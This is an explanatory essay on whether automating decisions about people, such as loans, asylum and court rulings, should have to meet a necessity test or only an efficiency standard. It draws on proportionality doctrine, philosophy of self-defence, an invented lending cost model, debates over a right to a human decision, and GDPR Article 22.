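# When a task can be done without AI, should that change the bar for automating it?

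## What is the difference between automating when needed and automating when efficient?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that clerks, managers or officials would otherwise make, such as who gets a loan or a job interview, or whose benefit claim should be checked again. People made these decisions before the software existed, and in most cases they still could. People disagree about whether that should affect the decision to automate. One position is that an organisation should automate a decision only when it must, because no gentler way of achieving the same aim would work as well. The other is that automation need only be worthwhile overall, regardless of what people could have done instead.

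Suppose a lender's staff have decided loan applications for years with a tolerable rate of mistakes, and a software company now offers a system that can decide them faster. The lender does not need the system, because its staff could continue to decide applications without it. But the system would save money and might spare some applicants a wrong decision.

Much depends on what the staff would still do after the purchase. A decision about a person is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone who has the authority, information and time to change the outcome, and who uses them. A loan officer who may overrule the system but sees only its score lacks the information. An officer who has the full file but only forty seconds to read it lacks the time. An officer who has all three but approves whatever appears on the screen isn't using them.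 If a person does meaningfully review the case, with software that scores, sorts or recommends, the decision is AI-assisted.

Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, found that software in European migration and asylum offices mostly assists officials and seldom replaces them. Software that only assists can still do harm. Between 2015 and 2020, the British Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials gave those rated riskier more scrutiny. When two campaigning organisations challenged this as discriminatory, the Home Office answered that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them, then withdrew it before a court could hear the case. The Dutch childcare benefits system did not make the final decisions either, yet thousands of families ended up in debt. A rule limited to solely automated decisions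 would therefore not cover most of the software in use.

A necessity test allows automation only if no less intrusive way of reaching the same aim would work as well. An efficiency standard allows it whenever its total benefits exceed its total costs, whether or not people could do the task. A lender that counts only its own wages and bad debts is not applying the efficiency standard, because the total also includes losses to creditworthy applicants whom the system wrongly rejects. The standard can therefore rule out a system that would be profitable for the lender.

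The phrase "can be done without AI" is also ambiguous. It may mean that people can do the task at all, that they can do it equally well, or that they can do it equally well at the same cost and speed. Nearly every decision about a person fits the first meaning, since people made loans with pen and ledger. A necessity test based on that meaning would forbid almost all automation, including automation that replaces terrible human judgement. It would hardly be a test of necessity, because a method that does the job badly is not a real alternative. Almost no task fits the third meaning, because few lenders buy a system that is no cheaper and no faster than their staff, so a test based on it would almost never prevent automation. The dispute is about what counts as an equally effective alternative, which is another way of achieving the aim to the same degree. "The same degree" clearly covers quality,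 but people disagree about whether it also covers cost and speed.

### The necessity step in constitutional law

The necessity test comes from constitutional law, where judges apply it when governments limit people's rights. It is one step in proportionality, a method for judging whether a measure serves a legitimate aim, is suited to it, is necessary, and is worth its burden. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy gave the method its best-known theoretical form. His *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014) illustrates the steps with cases from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. A law that made falconers pass a shooting examination failed for unsuitability, because shooting skill doesn't help anyone practise falconry properly. Few laws fail on suitability, and the next step, necessity, decides more cases. It requires the state to choose, of two means that are "broadly speaking,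 equally suitable", the one that interferes less with the right.

Alexy's example is a ban on puffed-rice sweets, many of them shaped like Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, which the government feared shoppers would mistake for chocolate. The court held that the ban was unnecessary because a duty to label the sweets would protect shoppers just as effectively while restricting the makers less. Alexy finds the necessity rule attractive because following it requires no sacrifice. Replacing the ban with a label makes the confectioner better off and the shopper no worse off, which is a Pareto improvement. A judge has to weigh the competing principles only when no such improvement remains, and the rule is then that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Petersen, in *Alexy and the “German” Model of Proportionality*, considers this only a partly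 accurate account of what the German court does, but it is the version that most clearly separates necessity from weighing.

The same test can be applied to a lender instead of a government. The lender's aim is good lending decisions, the measure is the automated system, and the alternative is the staff. If the staff decide as well as the system, and a decision by a person intrudes less on the applicant than a decision by a machine, the system fails at the necessity step and the analysis ends before the weighing step. If a machine's decision doesn't burden the applicant in some way, however, using staff spares the applicant nothing, and the test gives no reason to prefer them. Constitutional tests also do not normally bind a private lender directly. European data protection law does make necessity for a contract one of three grounds on which firms may take solely automated decisions with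 serious effects, but it is disputed how much of the constitutional reasoning applies to "necessity" in that law.

By Alexy's reasoning, keeping the lender's staff is not a Pareto improvement if they cost more than the system, because it leaves somebody worse off. A German court faced the same problem in a case that Borowski (2025) recounts in *La ponderación de los medios alternativos*. The legislature had banned hiring out workers in the construction industry to stop illegal employment and unpaid social contributions. A company in the trade objected that the state could simply enforce the existing law harder. The court did not deny that this would work as well with enough enforcement, which would obviously have burdened the company less. But it rejected the alternative because the legislature was entitled to regard the expense as unacceptable. Borowski remarks that "unacceptable" is the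 language of weighing, which the necessity step was supposed to exclude.

Borowski credits the jurist Rainer Dechsling with one way to make sense of the ruling. It uses an idea from the economists Kaldor and Hicks, that a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. Tougher enforcement would then count as a real alternative only if the companies' gain in freedom outweighed the burden on public funds. Cost would become part of the necessity test, but it would have to be weighed against the right and would not automatically override it.

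The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2021), upholding limits on private meetings during the pandemic, stated as settled law that a measure is unnecessary if an equally effective alternative intrudes less and "would not impose greater burdens on third parties or the general public". Some complainants had argued that the state should have regulated workplaces more strictly instead, but the court replied that this would only have shifted the burden onto other people. Under this rule, it matters who would pay for the lender's staff. If shareholders pay, the cost falls on the party that wants to automate and is hard to call a burden on third parties. If the lender raises fees to cover the cost, other borrowers pay it, and the staff may no longer count as an alternative, even under a fairly strict test.

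The same judgment gives the government the benefit of the doubt. The alternative must clearly be as effective in every respect, and the legislature has some latitude in judging whether it is. ForHumanity's *Necessity Assessment*, a 2026 draft from a charity that writes audit criteria for AI systems, instead puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which must demonstrate that its system is indispensable because no less intrusive means would achieve the same result with comparable effectiveness. The possible alternatives include solutions that use no technology, and cost-effectiveness alone does not justify a more complex solution where a simpler one exists. If nobody has measured how well the lender's staff decide, its case could easily go either way on the same facts, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Even people who write such tests can blur the distinction between necessity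 and efficiency. The glossary entry for the *Necessity Assessment* describes a finding that AI systems are the "only or best solution", which combines a necessity test ("only") with what becomes the efficiency standard if price is among the merits ("best").

### When the gentler option works slightly less well

Two options rarely work equally well, and Alexy's rule offers little help when the less intrusive one works nearly as well. The puffed-rice case may be an example. Borowski considers the label slightly less effective than the ban, presumably because some shoppers do not read labels, but far less restrictive. If he is right, the ban should have survived a strict necessity test, yet most people would still think the court was right to strike it down.

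The philosopher Seth Lazar works through the same difficulty in a higher-stakes setting in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012). He starts from the ordinary view that a defensive harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat by inflicting less, so killing an attacker is unnecessary if breaking her leg would be enough. Lazar objects that this view holds the chance of success constant, when real options differ in it. Suppose that shooting the attacker dead has a 0.9 chance of saving the defender's life, while disarming her, which would break her rib, has a 0.5 chance. Either option could avert the threat, so the ordinary view requires the defender to disarm her. It would require the same even if disarming her had only a 0.1 chance of working, which gives the defender's life no weight.

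An obvious fix is to consider only alternatives with an equal or better chance of success, a test with the same structure as Alexy's necessity step. But this fails in the opposite direction, because it gives the attacker's life almost no weight. If disarming her has a 0.85 chance of success and killing her has a 0.9 chance, the defender may kill her for the extra 0.05. Changing "equal" to "similar" would only change how large the difference must be before the same absurd result appears.

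Lazar concludes that judging necessity requires comparing options in pairs, considering both the harm each inflicts and the harm each averts. A defensive harm is necessary if, compared with each less harmful alternative, it provides enough extra protection to justify the extra harm, as judged by a reasonable person with the defender's evidence. For example, one option might inflict 10 units of harm and avert 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second is unnecessary because its five extra units of harm avert only four more.

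Necessity in this weighted sense could require the lender to keep its staff even if they do slightly worse than the system, provided that the system's small advantage isn't worth the added intrusion. It could also permit the system when the staff are exactly as accurate, because Lazar counts incidental burdens on the defender. If disarming the attacker works as well as killing her but leaves the defender with a broken arm, we have to ask whether avoiding the broken arm justifies killing her. Similarly, the lender's savings count in favour of the system but may not be enough to justify it. More than one option can also be permissible. A defender may choose a gentler and less reliable defence out of reluctance to kill, and the lender likewise wouldn't have to buy the system just because it was permissible.

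The analogy fails in one respect, which favours the applicant. Theories of self-defence discount the attacker's interests because she poses an unjustified threat. A loan applicant threatens nobody, so she is more like the bystander in Lazar's examples, whose interests are not discounted.

German judges have since moved some way towards the weighted view. Borowski quotes a September 2022 ruling in which the Constitutional Court accepted that a measure may be disproportionate if a less restrictive one is available and only slightly less effective. The court made this comparison in the final, weighing step. Borowski is unsure that it belongs there, because that step traditionally weighs one measure's burden against its benefit without considering alternatives. Borowski would prefer to give the comparison a separate place alongside the classic necessity test, but expects it to change few results,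 because courts allow legislatures to be a little wrong about the facts and small differences fall within that allowance.

### How the aim is described

The weak point of both accounts is that they take the aim as given. The lender's staff are an alternative to the system if the aim is to decide loans accurately, but only the system will do if the aim is to decide them accurately, today, and for five dollars. An organisation that defines its own aim can therefore pass any necessity test by writing the features of the product it wants to buy into that aim.

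The Supreme Court of Canada decided a dispute of this kind in 2009, in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*. Alberta had begun to require a photograph on every driving licence, ending an exemption for religious objectors that had lasted almost thirty years. Members of a Hutterite colony, who believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to be photographed, asked for licences without photographs, stamped as not valid for identification. The province replied that a complete bank of photographs prevents identity theft, because software can then check that nobody holds two licences.

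The majority warned courts against accepting an "unrealistically exacting or precise formulation" of the government's objective, because no alternative could ever match it. An alternative is good enough, it said, if it achieves the objective in a real and substantial way. The majority still upheld the photograph rule. Justice Abella, dissenting, argued that a few hundred Hutterites without photographs would make hardly any difference to identity theft in Alberta, since over 700,000 Albertans had no driving licence at all. The majority answered that the province's aim was to protect the integrity of the licensing system, not to reduce identity theft across the province. In its view, every missing photograph would leave a gap in that system, so the colony's proposal was not an alternative.

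Justice LeBel, also dissenting, thought the majority had stated a sensible principle but not followed it. LeBel would have let judges ask, while comparing alternatives, how fully the government's goal deserved to be achieved, and accept a gentler measure that achieved somewhat less of it. The majority answered that trimming the goal to make room for an alternative hides the real decision. They thought it more candid to admit that no gentler measure will do and then ask openly whether the benefit is worth the burden. This disagreement, in a case about driving licences, is close to the one between Lazar and Alexy. Both sides weigh the benefit against the burden, but they differ over whether to do so before or after calling the measure necessary.

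There is no formula for choosing the right level of description. Lazar faces a similar problem in describing actions (throwing a grenade is very risky in general, but perhaps not in precisely this way at precisely this spot) and admits to having no principled way to settle it. Still, some descriptions are more suspect than others. A lender that has always promised same-day answers can fairly count speed as part of its aim. That claim is less convincing if its customers have waited a week for years and it adopted the aim only after reading a vendor's brochure. Checking whether the aim came before the tool is not decisive, since new tools also give people reasonable new aims, but it catches the crudest cases.

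### The lender's choice in numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. The lender receives 10,000 applications a year. A decision by staff costs $25, and staff make errors in 12% of cases. A decision by the system, with human review, costs $5, and the error rate is 10%. Each error costs $500, counting losses to both the lender and applicants. Automation saves $20 a decision in running costs and an average of $10 in errors (2% of $500). The total gain is $30 a decision, or $300,000 a year.

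Two further costs belong on the other side, and neither appears on an invoice. Let v be the weight of a person's claim to a human decision. Let k be the cost of lost checking capacity, which is the skill, staff, authority and records that people need to find and correct an AI system's errors. Write c for the cost of a decision, e for the error rate and L for the loss per error, with H for humans and A for the automated system. The lender should automate if

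(c_H − c_A) + (e_H − e_A)L > v + k

With the figures above, the left side is $30, so automation is worthwhile unless v and k together exceed $30 an application. The system also passes a strict necessity test, because the staff make more mistakes and so are not an equally effective alternative. The remaining question is whether the benefit is worth the burden.

The two standards separate once the staff improve. The table keeps everything else fixed and changes only their error rate.

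| Staff error rate | Saving in running costs | Saving in errors | Gain per decision | Gain per year | Staff as effective as the system, cost aside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $20 | $10 | $30 | $300,000 | No |
| 10.1% | $20 | $0.50 | $20.50 | $205,000 | No |
| 10% | $20 | $0 | $20 | $200,000 | Yes |
| 8% | $20 | −$10 | $10 | $100,000 | Yes |

At a 10% error rate, the staff match the system. If a human decision is less intrusive, a strict test then forbids automation even though it would save $200,000 a year, unless the test counts cost as part of effectiveness. At 10.1%, the system passes the necessity step. The two rows differ by ten mistakes a year, worth $5,000. As defenders of the strict test can reply, passing that step is not approval, and ten mistakes may well count for too little at the next one. But at 10% the test refuses automation without weighing anything. The lender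 would also struggle to tell whether its staff's error rate was 10% or 10.1%. If it audited 500 decisions by staff and 500 by the system, the standard error of the difference between the two error rates would be nearly two percentage points.

The last row should worry defenders of the efficiency standard. The system makes 200 more mistakes a year than the staff would, yet with v and k at zero it still meets the standard because the savings outweigh the damage. The people harmed by those mistakes may not be the people who receive the savings. The Kaldor-Hicks criterion requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, and usually they do not. Equal error rates can also hide an uneven distribution of harm. Two processes may each err in 10% of cases while one concentrates its errors on a protected group, and a single figure for L does not show the difference. This is a form of disparate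 impact, which occurs when a rule or practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group.

It is also unclear how much human review $5 pays for. If price reflects time, a $5 decision gets at most a fifth of the attention that goes into a $25 one, and less after the software company takes its share. If that is enough for a reviewer to understand the file and change the outcome, the decision is AI-assisted, and v should be small because a person still decides. If it is not enough, the decision is in practice solely automated, and v applies in full.

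People who accept every figure in the table can still disagree about whether to automate, mostly because they disagree about v and k. If v is $10 and k is $5, the lender should automate in every row but the last. If v is $15 and k is $8, it should automate only in the first. Someone who thinks applicants are entitled only to an accurate and fair answer will set v near zero and see little use for a necessity test.

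A supporter of the strict test has more to explain, because no single value of v accounts for why $20 in savings is never enough at the necessity step while 50 cents' worth of accuracy is. The best explanation is probably that the two sums are different in kind, because the applicant shares in the benefit of accuracy while the savings may go entirely to someone else. This is a moral claim about whose benefit can justify a burden on whom, so better data on lending would not settle it.

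The size of k is more of an empirical matter. It depends on deskilling (losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task) and on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny). Deskilling is also hard to express as a sum per decision. Automating the first hundred loans takes away almost none of the lender's skill, but automating the last hundred may eliminate the whole department. Once the loan officers have all left, the result of the necessity test changes, because the lender can truthfully say, when the contract comes up for renewal, that it has no equally effective alternative.

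## Is being judged by a machine a burden that needs justifying?

A police officer who breaks someone's arm has to show that gentler handling would not have worked. A bank can move from paper ledgers to spreadsheets without showing that it needed to, even though its clerks managed well with paper. The difference is that the officer's act burdens somebody. Anyone who wants a necessity test for automation must therefore believe that having a machine make decisions about a person burdens that person.

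The burden also has to be separate from mistakes. The lender's calculation already has a term for errors, and v, the weight of a person's claim to a human decision, is added to it, so including wrongful refusals in v would count the same harm twice. Suppose two applicants have identical finances and neither can afford the loan, so refusing both is correct. A loan officer refuses one and software refuses the other, on the same day, on the same grounds and with the same letter. If the second applicant has a complaint that the first lacks, v is above zero.

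Even a real burden may not call for a necessity test. A bank that closes a branch burdens the customers who now have to take a bus, yet few people think the bank should have to prove that it couldn't have saved money another way. We usually demand proof of necessity when an act interferes with something a person has a claim to, such as bodily safety or privacy at home. Defenders of a right to a human decision have proposed several such claims.

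### Being treated as a case

In *From Digital Rights to International Human Rights* (2023), the international lawyer Yuval Shany collects the moral reasons that lawmakers give for the right. Some concern arbitrary or discriminatory results, which a well-built system could in principle avoid. These reasons do not distinguish the two refused applicants, since both got the correct answer. Other reasons do: the applicant cannot take part in the decision, the machine has no empathy, and it judges her "data shadow" instead of her.

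A person's data shadow is whatever somebody thought to record about them, such as income, debts and missed payments. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that relying too heavily on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. They add that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle and perhaps never will. But a loan officer with a scorecard also relies on a data shadow. If the problem is that the record leaves out too much, a fuller record would fix it, and software can process that too.

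A related complaint is that a machine judges a person by what similar people tend to do. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) accepts only a narrow version of it. He imagines a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief depends on what the screen showed. Huq thinks this difference matters when a decision assigns blame for a past act, because punishing people on the basis of statistics does not deter them. It matters much less for a forecast, such as whether a defendant released on bail will reoffend. Huq adds that even when blame is involved, deterrence is an interest of the state rather than the individual.

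That last step is too quick. A woman accused of benefit fraud because claimants like her often cheat has a grievance of her own, regardless of any effect on deterrence. But her grievance is about the evidence, and she would have the same one against an official who reasoned the same way.

Being judged by a machine can also be more dignified than being judged by a person. Someone who goes before an official may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger, who may judge her in seconds or dislike her. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants might feel a similar relief. The example proves little about decisions, because a chatbot that listens is very different from software that stops someone's income. Still, some applicants would surely choose the machine. If so, dignity is a better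 argument for letting people ask for a human than for forbidding the lender to automate.

### A judge who could be in the dock

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, also American law professors, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that people who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn. A juror who convicts today could be a defendant tomorrow, and must decide with that in mind. This makes the verdict a form of self-rule among equal citizens. They think this explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim that juries arose for this reason. In their view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

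This argument does not depend on accuracy. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say that it would hold even if machines became demonstrably better in every utilitarian sense. The second loan applicant therefore does have a complaint, because a machine that could never be in her position decided her case.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way, so it may be necessary only for human judges. This reply is plausible if the end is restraint, since a human judge who could never stand trial might be careless with other people's liberty, and there may be other ways to prevent carelessness in software. It is much weaker if the end is self-rule, because people governed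 by a wise and impartial ruler still do not govern themselves.

A bigger difficulty is that human deciders often could not be in the other person's place either. An official who rules on asylum claims is usually a citizen who will never need asylum, and a loan officer with a salary and savings does not risk refusal the way a poor applicant does. The argument is strong for criminal juries but much weaker for human decisions in lending, hiring or immigration.

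Henderson and Brennan-Marquez have since tied role-reversibility to mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Huq regards mercy as a poor foundation for a right, because it is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. Some mercy is written into law. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas 2024) gives the example of sentencing guidelines that treat repentance as a ground for leniency. Software might apply such a rule, but it would have to tell real repentance from feigned, which is hard even for judges. A defendant can hope for unwritten mercy but cannot demand it, and a lender does not normally owe it to anyone.

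### Someone who answers for the decision

Tasioulas, a philosopher of law, asks whether AI could replace appellate judges, and focuses on consistency in applying the law, where he takes the case for AI to be strongest. The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks only the result matters, so he would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas thinks the process matters too, because the rule of law exists to respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. He illustrates this with Plato's contrast between two doctors who might well prescribe the same medicine. One treats slaves by trial and error and hurries to the next patient without explaining anything, while the other treats free citizens, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient consents.

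The slave's doctor fails to provide the right kind of explanation. Researchers found that an image classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the picture, so its answers could be mostly right even though the snow justified none of them. Lex Machina forecasts American patent cases using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. Its forecasts may be very accurate, but a litigant who lost because of her law firm's name would have lost for no legal reason. Tasioulas argues that having a second program write a justification afterwards does not help, because that justification played no part in the result. Language models now write such justifications fluently, which makes Volokh's test easier to pass but does not answer Tasioulas's objection.

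Tasioulas accepts that simpler software that follows stated rules might avoid the problem, but such software still could not answer for its decisions. A judge commits to a ruling, and a losing litigant can value that commitment even while thinking the ruling wrong. Software cannot make such a commitment. The people who built and deployed it are responsible for the system, but their responsibility is spread over everyone it affects, whereas a judge answers to each litigant for the decision in their case. Tasioulas also values the reciprocity between a judge and a citizen who guide their conduct by the same law and recognise each other as doing so.

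The refused applicants show both the appeal of this argument and its limits. The first can ask the loan officer, "Why did you turn me down?", and an officer who used real judgement can defend the decision. In many banks, though, the officer could truthfully say only that head office sets the policy. Tasioulas anticipates the objection that real judges fall short too, since their stated reasons are often rationalisations, and replies that human judgement at least makes explanation and answerability possible, which gives people something to hope for. That hope isn't much use to an applicant whose loan officer never explains anything. The argument supports having people who answer for their decisions, which is close to meaningful human involvement, but it offers almost no defence of a clerk who signs every decision put in front of them.

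The person being judged may also have a reason that nobody foresaw. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person checked. A human decider's ability to listen is what matters most to anyone in Taylor's position.

Huq answers that we should consider the whole caseload, because a reviewer who can rescue Taylor can also overturn correct decisions. In 2005, the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some jurisdictions almost doubled. In one study, probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate overall. The people who appeal also aren't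 always those who were wronged. In an essay for the magazine *Psyche*, *What Should You Do When a Machine's Decision Does You Wrong?* (2021), Huq imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved, and winning. And if the law considers only a fixed list of facts, as a speed limit does, an unforeseen reason cannot change the outcome anyway.

This evidence damages Taylor's claim less than it seems to. Greater differences between judges show inconsistency, not necessarily more mistakes. A probation officer who overrides a score may only be reweighing facts that the tool already used, while Taylor could correct a fact that the check had got wrong. But a hearing can also come after an automated decision, if it comes soon enough. Shany quotes the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention, which gives people a right not to face a solely automated decision "without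 having his or her views taken into consideration". A claim to be heard supports a good appeal more directly than it supports a ban on automating the first decision.

### A better machine instead of a human

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The system would need sound training data and would have to meet its industry's normal standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. On this view, an error does not by itself wrong the person who suffers it. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that this will convict some innocent people, and a defendant can demand a sound system but not an infallible one. But those courts also let each convicted person appeal, which suggests that people are owed more than a sound system.

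The proposal covers only some government decisions. Huq would exclude tasks with nothing measurable to predict and decisions that require moral judgement, because Huq does not think machine learning can do these things. This reason is technical and not a concession to Tasioulas. The limit would therefore shift as the technology improved, whereas one based on role-reversibility would not.

*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) also concludes that the existing European right has failed both to secure accurate decisions and to protect dignity. Adams-Prassl proposes giving people a role before, after and above the automated process, so that they can shape it and contest its results without taking part in every decision. This would preserve much of what Tasioulas values, though not an individual judge who answers for each ruling.

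The right to a human decision has been spreading. Shany traces it from a French law of 1978 to European, American and Chinese legislation and an African Union treaty, and thinks it is well on its way to becoming a human right. *The right to human decision* (2026) reports that governments and political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population support it. Some versions ban certain decisions, some let people opt out and some only provide an appeal. The number of supporters is also weaker moral evidence than it seems, because lawmakers copy one another's laws. For example, the European Union adopted a version of the French law in 1995, which its later rules replaced. Shany acknowledges that the project mostly describes how lawmakers have justified the right, according to the summary of a 2023 talk, *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*.

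In *AI: We May Not Need a New Human Right*, two other human rights lawyers, Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2023), doubt that a new right would achieve much. They point out that new law is slow and costly to negotiate and can take decades to understand. They argue that data protection, discrimination and human rights law already cover most of the harm, if somebody enforces them, and they would make impact assessments, human supervision and complaints procedures compulsory. Their objection is to a new legal instrument and leaves open whether automation burdens people, so someone who sets v quite high could agree with all of it.

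### What human decisions cost

Being judged by a human also carries burdens, which the discussion so far has left out. Tasioulas reports a study of American asylum cases, randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An applicant who draws the first judge has a strong complaint about the process even if her own refusal was correct. People also bring prejudice to decisions, and they are slow. Tasioulas puts the backlog of court cases at 30 million in India and 100 million in Brazil.

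A claimant waiting for a decision gets no money, just like one the office has refused, but the delay is easy to overlook because nobody has decided anything. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a benefits office takes 60 days to decide a claim, that software takes one day and is equally accurate, and that each day of waiting costs an eligible claimant $5 in late fees and interest. Waiting for the human decision then costs her $295 more. Unless being judged by a person is worth more than that to her, a rule that requires a human decision for her protection leaves her worse off.

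This is a better argument for automation than the lender's savings, because the person who bears the burden also gets the benefit and could reasonably be allowed to choose. But the argument is weaker if the office could decide in a week with more staff, because the delay would then come from its budget and not from human judgement. Whether the law should require the office to spend that money is the same problem the German court faced when a company proposed stricter enforcement instead of a ban.

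Once human decisions count as burdensome, preferring them by default also needs a defence. A consistent necessity test would sometimes forbid the human decision, because using a machine would be a less burdensome way to achieve the same aim. Some legal scholars already argue for a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, where it outperforms people. Defenders of the human default can answer that staff can reduce inconsistency and delay, whereas a machine can never be a fellow citizen. That is true, but it does little for an asylum seeker if nobody has reduced those faults.

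### What people prefer

If being judged by a machine is a burden, we would expect people to avoid it even when the machine is better. There is some evidence that they do. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would personally choose an algorithm, as saying that the criminal offenders Dhami has worked with still prefer a human judge "even knowing that the human judge might make more errors". This is the right comparison, but it is one researcher's impression and comes without numbers.

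Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* refers to research in which people rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference called the human-AI fairness gap. Such ratings are hard to interpret unless participants know how often each judge is wrong, because someone who calls the human fairer may just expect fewer mistakes. Huq cites a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. The survey compared in-person care with remote care, so it reveals little about whether a human or a machine should decide.

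In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found far fewer defective pipes. The preference for human decisions apparently persisted despite a large loss of accuracy. But these were decisions about where to dig, and residents may have distrusted the authorities more than the software, so we can't tell from Flint how people feel about a machine judging them personally.

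Psychologists call this pattern "algorithm aversion", and their explanations for it have different moral implications. Some people don't know why algorithms perform well, or believe that experts know things no algorithm could. Their aversion should weaken as they learn more. Others want some control over what happens to them, or object morally to a machine passing judgement, and lower error rates don't address either concern. People also forgive a machine's mistake less readily than a person's. The most useful experiment would therefore be to tell participants the error rates of both the machine and the human, let them choose which one decides a case in which they have something at stake, and then ask them why.

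Preferences may also change. *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in the legal journal The Regulatory Review, suggests that demand for human decisions may in time give way to demand for decisions by AI. Shany concedes in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* (2024) that not every personal preference deserves recognition as a right. But an efficiency standard adds up all the costs, so if people really are distressed by a machine's decision, their distress belongs in the total. Even someone who rejects a right to a human decision altogether may therefore have to set v somewhat above zero.

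### How large v should be

For Volokh, v is zero, and for Huq it is close to zero in the predictive tasks that suit machines. The lender's only reason to care that its staff could do the job would then be the loss of checking capacity.

A fixed v fits the idea that everyone has the same dignity whatever the decision, but it gives odd results. If v is $15, it may sometimes be enough to justify keeping a loan officer, but it is too small to matter in criminal sentencing, where a small gain in accuracy is worth thousands of dollars. Raising v to $5,000 to protect defendants would mean that no library could justify automating its fines.

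A weight that grows with the stakes avoids this. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) similarly proposes that decision-makers owe more care to people who might suffer more harm. Before applying a data-driven rule to someone, they should try to rule out that she is an exception to it, and be more thorough the more harm she might suffer. Tasioulas likewise expects the answer to vary with the area of law and the values at stake.

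Higher stakes do not automatically favour the human, though, because they also make mistakes more expensive. Suppose v is a share r of L, the loss from a wrong decision. Leaving out checking capacity, the lender's condition for automating becomes

e_H − e_A > r − (c_H − c_A)/L

Suppose r is 1% and automation saves $20 in running costs per decision (both figures are invented). If a mistake costs $500, the right-hand side is minus three percentage points, so the lender may automate even if the system makes almost three more mistakes per hundred decisions than its staff do. If a mistake costs $500,000, the right-hand side is almost exactly one percentage point. The savings barely matter, and the system's error rate has to be lower than the staff's by about r. A growing weight therefore works like the efficiency standard when little is at stake and like a demanding necessity test when a great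 deal is. Unlike any fixed v, it also explains why savings might not justify a burden that greater accuracy would.

The size of r should depend on how much room the decision leaves for judgement. It is near zero for a speed camera, because an officer reading the same number would have nothing to add. It is much larger when the question is whether a parent may keep a child, because an unforeseen reason may be decisive and the parent has strong reason to want a person who can hear it and answer for the result. For criminal verdicts, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would reject the calculation entirely, because their argument applies however accurate the machine becomes. Error rates are also hardest to measure when there is a lot of room for judgement, because reasonable people disagree about which decisions were mistakes. It may therefore be impossible to show that a machine meets the required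 margin, even if it does.

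## Does European law forbid automating what a person could decide?

The best-known legal rule here is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It forbids organisations from making important decisions about people by software alone, with three exceptions. A lender or an employer will usually want to use the exception for decisions that are "necessary" for a contract, but the GDPR does not define "necessary". Rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, support both a strict reading, under which automation is not necessary if a loan officer could do the job well, and a looser one, under which it may be enough that automation gives better results. Since November 2025, the EU's institutions have been working on an amendment that could make it largely irrelevant whether a loan officer could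 make the decision.

### Which decisions the article covers

Article 22 applies to solely automated decisions about a person that have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. Cancelling someone's contract or refusing a social benefit has legal effects. The category of similar effects is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Article 22 therefore covers the lender's system if nobody meaningfully reviews its refusals, but it does not cover most targeted advertising.

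In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, finished its guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR. Under these, Article 22 still covers a decision if a person only rubber-stamps a score, as Rijo (2026) summarises in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The article does not stop a lender from buying a scoring system. It matters only if the lender wants to remove the person from the decision, or to keep one for show.

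The Court of Justice considerably widened the article's scope in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA answered only in general terms, saying that its method was a trade secret and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

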